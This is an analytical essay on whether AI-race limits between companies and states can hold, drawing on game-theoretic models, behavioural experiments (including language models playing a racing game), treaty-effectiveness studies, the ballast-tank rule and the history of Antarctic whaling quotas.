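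Each country values a pause that both keep at 2.5, an unanswered breakout of its own at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while its rival advances at 0.6. These are the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If inspectors catch a breakout in time, the victim restarts its programme and the cheat gets only the open race. With m findings a month on average and a window of w months, a country will comply if

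m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.38

With a 12-month window, about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months, would be enough to deter a breakout. Inspectors would then have only a 32% chance of catching it in time, which deters the cheat because it would gain 0.7 if it got away with the breakout and lose 1.5 if it were caught. But a government that cared about the breakout itself, and not only about its rival's incentives, might find a 68% chance of missing it hard to accept.

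The countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating and pays 27 for each unit of m, so it will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. After month 18.9 of the pause, the window is shorter than that. More monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for it.

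If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement, because the window would have to be 13.8 months, longer than it is on the first day. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the pause only until month 10.9. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because the pause becomes more valuable to both.

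A closer race makes the agreement harder to keep. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause could start at the original monitoring cost. Faster growth in computing power has a similar effect. If computing power doubled every three months, the last date would again be month 10.9. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips could therefore last longer.

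The dates depend heavily on values that Gan chose, and Gan says no evidence guides the values of survival and control behind the four payoffs. The payoffs also assume a 40% risk of catastrophe in an open race, while the model's simulation gives 80% for a race that starts on the first day. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the threat credible, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the version where full-speed development by one country carries a 25% risk, cooperation lasts until month 0.1, or about three days.

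Gan also assumes that passing the frozen leader is decisive in itself. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first counted, the follower's breakout would not be decisive. In every variant Gan tries that has a response window, the window shrinks as computing power grows. This paper is also a single-author preprint.

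### States that might prefer to stop

Gan assumes that each country would rather break out than cooperate. Roussel and colleagues ask when this would be true. In their model two states choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be larger than anything a state could win.

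For two equally capable states, with W = 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed, their formulas imply two cutoffs for C. If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If coming second is less disastrous, with W = 0.7, the cutoffs fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the states are unequal, the leader can pause out of fear of catastrophe while the follower races to overtake it.

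In the middle range, states need confidence in each other more than they need punishment. But the range is defined by how bad governments think a loss of control would be, and nobody has measured that. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate is rising, citing opinion polls, expert letters and the founding of AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This is evidence of concern, but not of willingness to stop. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely.

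Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about fear of disaster. Tan models a race already under way in which the second to arrive gets almost nothing. If a disaster would ruin a state whether it or its rival caused it, the harm is the same whether the state deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision. Making the catastrophe worse therefore does not slow anyone down, and only widens the range of conditions under which racers deploy a system that they expect to do more harm than good.

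The models differ on whether holding back changes anything. In Tan's model, a racer expects its rival to deploy whatever it does. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses may still win, and win safely. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a company that slows down may find that its rival slows down too. If governments believed that their rivals would deploy regardless, they would behave as Tan predicts, even if that belief were false.

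Tan proposes sharing the prize with the loser or making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm. A court could collect such a payment from a company but not from a major power.

### The same equations for companies and states

Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the equations, a racer's behaviour depends on how much its rival's progress hurts it, how long it can hide its own, and how much it fears the disaster, not on whether it wants profit or security. A state with a secret programme could probably hide its progress for longer than a company that has to sell its AI models, and this would make states harder to restrain even if they wanted exactly what companies want.

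Gan's company model assumes that every company obeys the common rule and that no one pays for inspectors. Gan notes that a secret advance would still improve a company's odds of winning, but leaves the problem of detecting it to the country model. The 69 months in the company model and the 18.9 in the country model therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that companies are far easier to restrain. The company model shows the benefit of a rule that every company obeys, and it assumes a government able and willing to impose one.

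That government has a foreign rival. In the country model, if the leader's companies all followed the 0.06% rule, a racing follower would overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until the end, the leader's companies would have to use at least 0.85% of their computing power for capability research. The best constant share that keeps the lead, with safety spending unchanged, is about 2.5%. The worldwide risk of catastrophe is then 57%, compared with 80% if everyone races. In the company model, which has no foreign rival, the common rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6%. Most of what a government could gain by restraining its own companies therefore depends on whether it can also restrain the other state.

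## What experiments show about racing, framing and falling behind

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company often slows down or races depending on what it expects its rival to do. Experiments can test whether people behave this way with money at stake, though the players are usually members of the public and the money is a few pounds.

### Two companies racing for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to run a company racing for "technological supremacy". Each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, earnings and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the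 last, so races averaged nine rounds.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only winners who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with their share of Unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

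In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each player gets 59 units if both always play Safe, but can expect only about 7 if both always play Unsafe. A player who makes a single Unsafe move against a rival who makes none takes the whole prize at a 10% risk, and can expect 99. Each player is therefore tempted to edge ahead, but both do badly if they keep matching each other's Unsafe moves. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always play Unsafe expect 61 units each, slightly more than two who always play Safe.

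No player in this game had promised to play Safe, so an Unsafe move was not a defection. The game includes the contest for a prize in Gan's model but not the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. But from the second round on, people played Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for risk did not predict Unsafe play.

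The 10% group, which the researchers recruited later, played Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that accounted for nationality, age, sex and the influence of paired players on each other. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

The study's main findings are patterns the researchers looked for after their predictions failed. They used 2,888 choices by 338 people to estimate what made an Unsafe move more likely. In the table, a positive coefficient means an Unsafe move was more likely, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

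| | Ignoring the player's first move | Allowing for the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) |
| Each step ahead of the rival | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Extra effect of each step ahead if the player's own last move was Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | not included | 0.217 (p below 0.1) |

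Based on the right-hand column, for a player who has just played Safe and would otherwise have a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next, an Unsafe move by the rival raises that chance from 50% to about 65%. Being a full step behind raises it from 50% to about 57%.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level only if the regression includes the player's first move. It also applies only to players who had just played Safe. For players who had just played Unsafe, the third row outweighs the second, so being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play.

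The finding about the rival's last move holds up better, but it also depends on the method. The coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the type of regression the researchers had registered, which gives each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. The researchers caution that each player's choices depend on everything both have done before, so the coefficients do not isolate cause and effect.

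If company executives and officials also tend to match their rivals, who moves first matters a great deal. A limit that prevented the first breach would also prevent the breaches it would have provoked. The experiment gives no evidence that this tendency is weaker among companies than among states, since every player ran a company.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so this is not an independent check on their work. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played Unsafe 22% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

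OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, but it chose its moves differently. In a statistical model the researchers trained to predict the next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied more, showing all eleven of the common patterns into which the researchers sorted the sequences of moves, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

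Telling a model to act as a risk-loving executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models kept track of the race. The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. When they presented the same rules through eight different stories, it played Unsafe between 0% and about 33% of the time, depending on the story. Using such a model to compare companies with states might only measure its reaction to the wording.

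### What the players are told they are playing

People also react to wording. In *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004), American college students, and Israeli pilots and their instructors, played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that was called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. The name changed how much people cooperated, in the first round and overall, by far more than people asked to predict the players' moves had expected. Players' reputations did not predict who cooperated. A negotiator who relies on a company's or a government's reputation for keeping its word could be misled in the same way.

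*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that several later studies also found more cooperation under the name Community Game. It describes a 1974 experiment by Eiser and Bhavnani that comes closer to comparing companies with states. People cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma when told it represented "international negotiations" than when told it represented "economic bargaining".

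This result does not contradict Lipson's view that cooperation is easier in economic affairs, because his argument was about payoffs and monitoring, and Eiser and Bhavnani changed only how the game was described. "Negotiations" also sounds more like a search for agreement than "bargaining" does, whoever is taking part. Neither label mentions an attack or an arms race, so the result does not show how people behave when they fear a military rival. It does suggest that people do not automatically see a state as the harder partner.

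How much of a scenario's story language models are given affects what they choose. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented high-stakes scenarios, each based on a simple game from game theory. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival faces the same choice. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept the limits.

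In the 490 scenarios built on the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the same model both cooperated 47% of the time on average. The averages for individual models ranged from 2% to 98%. When the story was removed and only the payoffs were left, the models defected about 91% of the time. An analyst who asks a language model for advice on an AI treaty could therefore get a different answer by describing the treaty as a table of numbers instead of in words.

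Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does, contracts made things worse. Models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games in which neither gave way rose from 6% to 38%. These contracts were simulated in a prompt, with no inspectors or courts to enforce them. Still, they illustrate how being sure of a rival's restraint can make it tempting to exploit, a danger that the usual talk of building trust can miss.

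### Race talk and public opinion

Race framing means presenting AI development as a national contest that must be won, usually against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US politicians use this framing to oppose regulation. The paper cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. This is evidence that politicians find the argument useful, but not that it changes voters' minds.

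In the seven-country survey reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in the United Kingdom and the two main rivals, China and the United States. People who thought AI was risky were more supportive of regulation, and political ideology made no clear difference. But the question was about regulation in general, so someone could agree strongly and still oppose a limit that a foreign rival might ignore.

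A survey experiment could test whether race framing makes people reject limits altogether or only limits that they think the rival will break. It would ask all respondents about a cap on AI training, after telling a random half of them that China, or for Chinese respondents the United States, was close behind. If support was lower in that half, the researchers could add a sentence saying that inspectors would check both countries, then see how much of the support came back.

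### Role-playing exercises

In wargames such as Intelligence Rising, participants spend several hours playing the leaders of governments and AI companies and reacting to each other as the technology advances. Unlike the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, they can negotiate, form alliances, keep secrets and break promises.

Exercises of this kind are good at finding things that the designers of an agreement had not thought of. For example, the player running a company might avoid a cap on training by renting computers in a country that has not signed. This is useful to learn even from a small sample, because the loophole exists even if only one group in twenty finds it. Exercises can also show officials what it is like to have an hour to respond to an ambiguous report of a rival's breach.

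These exercises are much worse at showing how likely a breach is. The organisers decide how dangerous the technology is and what the winner gains, and these choices affect how hard the players race. Players don't suffer the real consequences of losing a war, and people who volunteer for an exercise about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. If players running governments broke more agreements than players running companies, the difference could come from their motives or from the powers the organisers gave them.

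### How to set profit against security

None of these experiments directly compares a profit motive with a fear of attack. Fernández Domingos and Han's race would be a good starting point for doing so, because its rules are simple and a new experiment could keep the payoffs the same while changing whom the players represent.

The experimenter would let each pair sign an agreement to play Safe, so that an Unsafe move would count as defection. Half of the pairs would act as companies competing for customers, and half as defence ministries that fear each other's weapons. If the ministries broke more agreements when the payments were the same, the difference would come from the security motive.

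A second change would separate the motive from the consequences of losing. In the existing game, the loser keeps the earnings from each round. In half of the company pairs and half of the ministry pairs, the loser would forfeit everything, as a defeated country might. If people defected more when losing was ruinous, and the label made no difference, a company facing bankruptcy might be as hard to restrain as a state that fears defeat.

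The experimenter could then hide each player's moves for three rounds in some races, to imitate a secret programme, and in other races fine some of the players caught cheating. Players in all versions would face the same odds of detection and the same fines. Companies face courts and states mostly do not, but an experiment that included this difference from the start could not separate the effect of motive from the effect of enforcement.

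The experiment would need a fairly large number of players. The 8-point difference in Unsafe play between the 10% and 60% groups was about a third of a standard deviation. An experimenter would need about 140 people playing companies and 140 playing ministries to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size between them, and about 360 of each to detect a 5-point difference. Both figures are too low because the choices of paired players are not independent. Testing whether the label matters more when losing is ruinous would take several times as many people.

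Even a clear result would be limited evidence, because the participants play for small sums. Repeating the experiment with company managers and defence officials would help, but they would not have shareholders, voters or a real enemy to worry about during the game.

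## What studies of many treaties show

Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, with far more at stake than the few pounds a player loses by breaking a promise in an experiment. For *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched about 24,000 records for statistical studies of what treaties among more than two countries achieved. They found 224 studies, and 82 gave enough detail to combine in a single analysis covering 53 treaties.

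Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters wanted. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty before the World Trade Organization, was associated with lower rates of child labour, while the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with higher ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, suggests that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic reward and face few consequences for breaking them. A voluntary AI pledge could attract signatories for the same reason.

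These results seem to confirm Lipson's view that states keep economic agreements more easily than security ones, but the evidence on security is thin. Poirier and Hoffman say that treaties outside trade and finance have either not worked or had too little rigorous study to show that they did, and the analysis cannot tell which. The review also grew out of an interest in health. Its published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed environment, finance, health, human rights, humanitarianism and trade as examples of the fields it would compare, and did not mention security.

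Trade treaties may also look stronger partly because their effects are easier to measure. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and health, the researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic, normally the size of the effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). The same effect measured with a hundred times as much data has a Z-statistic about ten times as large. Trade economists have yearly figures for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas few states have tried to build a nuclear weapon.

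Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Verifying an AI limit could still be useful, because in Fearon's formula detection deters cheating when a response follows, and many of these treaties did not provide for one.

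### Treaties that ask for little

Other scholars have been more optimistic. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and others argued that states generally comply with their treaties, with little need for punishment. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, on governments' limited capacity or on changed circumstances.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but questioned the conclusions drawn from it. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, counts the wrong notes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. States also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.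 Because of this selection problem, high compliance may mean only that the treaty required little.

Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the agreement deepens. Two countries that would otherwise charge tariffs of 100% can sustain a 5% cut if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. The deepest cut they can sustain, about 37%, requires permanent retaliation.

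On this measure, most Cold War arms control was shallow. The US-Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The START agreement went deeper, cutting warheads by about 40%, but the Soviet political system was collapsing by then, so it is hard to say how many weapons the Soviets would have built without the agreement. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying gases, was also shallow, since most of the cuts it required came before states ratified it.

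The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the deepest arms treaty of its time, had the most trouble with compliance. Two American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by 20%. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about or suspected.

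If a cap on AI training were set above anything companies planned to train, they would all comply from the first day. Their compliance would not show whether they would obey a cap that prevented training they wanted to do.

### Did the treaty change anything?

Researchers can address the selection problem by comparing states that signed a treaty with similar states that did not. Political scientists have argued over how to do this for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions.

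In records of up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted such payments in 26% of yearly observations and other states in 76%. In 2000, Beth Simmons estimated that, after allowing for economic conditions and other measurable differences, signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought signatories kept their promise because they wanted to protect their reputation with the markets.

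von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared this with testing a drug by letting patients decide whether to take it. The IMF usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. In those last four years, their behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed.

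Some reasons governments signed, such as a real commitment to open markets, do not appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that allowed unmeasured causes of signing to affect restrictions too. In this model, signing made a state 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She interprets this to mean that the treaty mainly screened states, admitting those that were already willing to comply.

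Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has more to lose by breaking its word. The treaty may also have caused some of the improvement before signing, since a government might have removed restrictions early because it planned to sign.

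They also found that one variable in von Stein's model identified signatories almost perfectly, which made the model's estimates unreliable. They traced most of the gap between the two results to how each study allowed for the time since a state's last restriction. When they used von Stein's method of handling time in Simmons's model, the effect for states one year past their last restriction was about 12 points, close to the 13 they got for the same group when they reran von Stein's model. This weakens the case that selection explained the gap, but it also means that Simmons's 27 points depended heavily on how her model handled time.

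Simmons and Hopkins matched 42 to 47 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data, with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions, similar economies and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 43 points, so the treaty probably had some effect, but its size is very uncertain. Matching also cannot account for differences that nobody measured.

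The timing of a study can also skew its results. States were least likely to impose restrictions in the year they signed, partly because the IMF generally did not let a member sign while it had restrictions in place. Hoffman and colleagues found larger effects in studies that evaluated treaties at signing than in studies that looked at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change governments' behaviour. But governments may also behave better at signing than they do later, so these studies may overstate a treaty's lasting effect.

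The same caution applies to the White House Accord. If its six signatories turn out to be more careful than other developers, they may have been more careful before they signed. A researcher would need records of how each company tested its models before September 2026 to tell whether the accord changed their behavior.

Screening can be useful, because a club that admits only willing members can agree on stricter rules. But neither the United States nor China can get what it wants from a limit on the AI race that leaves out the other. An agreement between them has to make at least one of them go slower than it otherwise would.

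### A treaty against building the bomb

In a 2016 article, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the selection problem for a security agreement, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. All but five of the treaty's members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu used statistical methods to account for the preferences that lead states to join, and concluded that membership made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

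This is some of the best evidence that a security treaty can change what states do, as well as attract states that would have complied anyway. But it rests on few cases, because most members probably never wanted nuclear weapons. Three of the states that wanted them most, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined. Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they were members, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested a weapon.

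The Non-Proliferation Treaty also demanded least from the states that were furthest ahead. The five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but kept their weapons. An AI treaty modelled on it might keep other countries out of the race while the United States and China carried on. To cap those two as well, it would need limits on the leaders, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not attempt to set.

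### Tanker owners and two rules

The clearest evidence on profit-driven companies comes from oil tankers. After unloading, tankers traditionally took seawater into their empty cargo tanks for stability, then pumped the oily water overboard before loading the next cargo. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge. Ronald Mitchell, whose work Downs and colleagues discuss, found that the limit had little success until 1978, with tankers discharging three to thirty times the legal amount.

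In 1978 governments added a different kind of rule, which required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks made ships more expensive and left less room for cargo, so owners had good reason to avoid them. Yet Mitchell found that compliance was almost perfect.

The industry still wanted profit, but a missing ballast tank was easier to detect than a breach of the discharge limit. To prove an illegal discharge, somebody had to catch a ship in the act, often far from land, and show that the oil came from that ship. An inspector can look for a ballast tank in any port at any time, and an owner cannot remove it for one voyage and put it back for the next.

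The penalty changed as well. Tankers needed a certificate showing that they met the rules, and governments could detain a ship without one or bar it from their ports. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine. A ship without the tank cannot trade if inspectors check for it at every port.

Mitchell and others took the case as evidence that better design and transparency can solve compliance problems. Downs and colleagues argued that the power to detain ships was just as important. Because the new rule made breaches both easier to see and costlier, the case cannot show how much each change contributed. The case largely avoids the selection problem, because the same industry faced both rules and both went against its commercial interest.

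A promise not to train an AI model beyond a certain size is closer to the discharge limit, while a requirement to build monitoring equipment into every large data centre is closer to the ballast tank rule. The monitoring requirement would work as well as the ballast tank rule did only if somebody could stop data centres without the equipment from operating.

### Commercial and security agreements compared

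The success of trade treaties is weak evidence about whether companies are easy to restrain, because these treaties mainly restrain governments, which promise not to tax or block imports, and give exporters access to new markets. They can even make companies harder to regulate. *US and EU Free Trade Agreements and implementation of policies* found that countries with a US trade agreement were 37 percentage points less likely than others to have fully implemented graphic health warnings on tobacco. Other differences between the countries may explain part of this association.

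When governments broke GATT rules, it was often because domestic companies wanted protection. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders kept the penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they could cheat when an important industry demanded it. Companies' pursuit of profit can therefore lead states to defect too. Trade rules survive such defections partly because, as Lipson argued, an unfair tariff rarely threatens a country's existence.

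Trade treaties also have stronger enforcement. Under GATT, members had to agree unanimously before one of them could retaliate, and they authorized it only once. Under the WTO, retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments of the Uruguay Round without this change. Trade treaties might do better because of their subject or their penalties, and it is hard to separate the two by comparing fields.

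A fair test would compare commercial and security agreements that asked for equally large sacrifices and had equally good inspections and penalties. The ballast-tank rule and the Washington Naval Treaty come closer than most pairs, since both barred ship designs that some owners or navies wanted. The tanker owners complied, while several navies cheated. But a tanker has to enter foreign ports to earn money, and officials there can board and detain it. Warships have legal immunity in foreign ports, and navies needed no foreign inspector's certificate to put to sea. In this respect, an AI company that sells its models abroad resembles the tanker owner, and a government with a classified data centre resembles the navy.

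## Whaling and fishing: profit against international limits

Unlike oil tankers, which have to call at foreign ports, the Antarctic whaling fleets of the twentieth century worked for months on the high seas and cut up their catch on board. Until 1972, the only inspectors they had to carry came from their own governments. Their record shows how companies treat an international limit when no outsider is watching. It also lets us compare companies with states, because the Soviet government owned one of the largest fleets.

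### Companies that agreed to catch less

The whaling companies limited themselves before governments did, because overproduction had driven down the price of whale oil. In the 1930/31 season, 41 factory ships, which process whales at sea, and 200 smaller catcher boats produced 3.6 million barrels in the Antarctic. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* describes the agreement that the companies, mostly Norwegian and British, reached in June 1932. Each expedition received a quota that it could sell, so the owners of old ships could earn money by retiring them and selling their quotas. Catches fell by about a third.

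The arrangement fell apart within a few years. Unilever, which produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, broke with the second year's agreement. Later, a Norwegian company that had recommended a general lay-up of ships announced that it had independently sold two seasons' oil to Unilever. Germany and Japan, which had no part in the agreement, also sent fleets, Germany as part of a policy of national self-sufficiency. Norwegian law forbade Norwegians to work on foreign whaling ships, but top gunners broke the law when offered enough money. The government did little about this because it did not want to offend Germany, which bought much of Norway's oil. In 1937/38 the fleets killed 46,000 whales, more than in any previous season.

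### A shared quota and a race to fill it

In December 1946, 15 governments signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, which created the International Whaling Commission. They limited each Antarctic season to 16,000 blue whale units, a measure the companies had devised in the 1930s. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, since these were supposed to yield about the same amount of oil. Three scientists had proposed the limit in 1944 without knowing how many whales there were. One of them admitted that if the limit was too high, "whaling will soon be a thing of the past".

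The convention did not let the commission divide the quota among countries or ships, so every fleet drew on the same 16,000 units. Fleets reported their catch weekly to a bureau in Norway, which closed the season when the quota was nearly used up. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell 1993) explains that each fleet therefore raced to take the largest share. With 20 fleets, a crew that spared a whale gave up all the profit from it and could expect about a twentieth of any later benefit. The hazard externality in Gan's model of AI companies has the same structure.

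Between 1949/50 and 1951/52 the number of catcher boats rose from 216 to 270, while the total catch stayed at about 16,000 units. The average boat's catch fell from 74 units to 59. The companies were spending more to divide up the same catch.

Reported catches barely exceeded the limit in these years. The bigger problem was that the limit was too high and did not cap each species separately. Blue whales soon became too rare to support a fleet on their own, but crews hunting fin whales could still shoot every blue whale they met. In 1954 the commission's scientists thought 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable but recommended 14,500 because they expected governments to reject a sharper cut. Holt notes that company representatives sat close behind the national commissioners or in the delegations themselves.

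Under the convention, a government that objects to a decision in time does not have to obey it. When the commission voted in 1955 to lower the limit to 14,500, starting with the 1956/57 season, the Netherlands objected. Britain, Norway, Japan, the United States and others then objected too, probably because they did not want to obey a limit that a competitor could ignore.

In 1959 the Netherlands and Norway left the International Whaling Commission after failing to agree on national shares, and the commission set no limit for the next two seasons. The five Antarctic whaling countries agreed on shares in 1962, outside the commission. The Dutch held up the talks near the end over a difference of ten blue whale units. They won a share of 900 units but caught 457 in the first season.

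By then there was much less to share. The limit fell to 9,000 units in 1963/64 and 4,500 in 1965/66, and the commission replaced it with separate limits for each species in the Antarctic in 1972. According to Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s*, the blue whale population fell from 340,000 to 5,000. Governments imposed the strictest limit, a moratorium on commercial whaling, when companies had the least to lose from it. The commission voted for the moratorium in 1982, and it took effect in 1986. Our World in Data notes that scarce whales and cheaper substitutes for whale products had already made the industry less profitable.

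### Why an owner might finish off the stock

Competition is not the only reason that whalers took so many whales. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark showed that a company that owned every whale, and so had no rivals, might still choose to kill them all. In the words of Jeremy Cherfas, a reporter who covered the commission's meetings, "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea", so the company could earn more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds than by leaving them to breed.

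Suppose a company owns 10,000 whales, makes a profit of $10,000 on each one it kills, and the whale population grows by 4% a year. If it kills only the 400 whales added each year, it earns $4 million a year forever. If it kills them all, it earns $100 million at once. Invested at 10%, that money brings in $10 million a year, so the company earns more by killing them all. At 3%, it would bring in only $3 million a year, so the company would keep the whales.

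A stock also grows more slowly as it gets closer to the number that the ocean can support. If K is that number, g the stock's fastest growth rate and r the return on money, the most profitable stock to keep in the standard model is

x = (K / 2) × (1 − r / g)

With a carrying capacity (K) of 100,000 whales and a maximum growth rate (g) of 5% a year, an owner who could earn 2% a year on other investments would keep 30,000 whales and catch 1,050 a year. If other investments returned 4%, the owner would keep 10,000 and catch 450 a year. If they returned 5% or more, the owner would keep none. The largest catch the stock could sustain is 1,250 a year, from 50,000 whales, but an owner would choose this only if other investments earned nothing.

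The formula assumes that the last whale costs no more to catch than the first. In practice, rare whales are expensive to find, and Clark's argument holds only if even the last ones are worth hunting. Blue whales came close to meeting this condition because whalers could cover the cost of a voyage by catching fin whales. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) found that when profits do not rise in proportion to the catch, extinction pays only if the stock is already small. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) added that if a species cannot recover below some minimum number, finishing off a small enough stock can pay at any interest rate. If the stock shrinks while limits are delayed, even an owner who once had reason to conserve it may therefore have less reason to do so.

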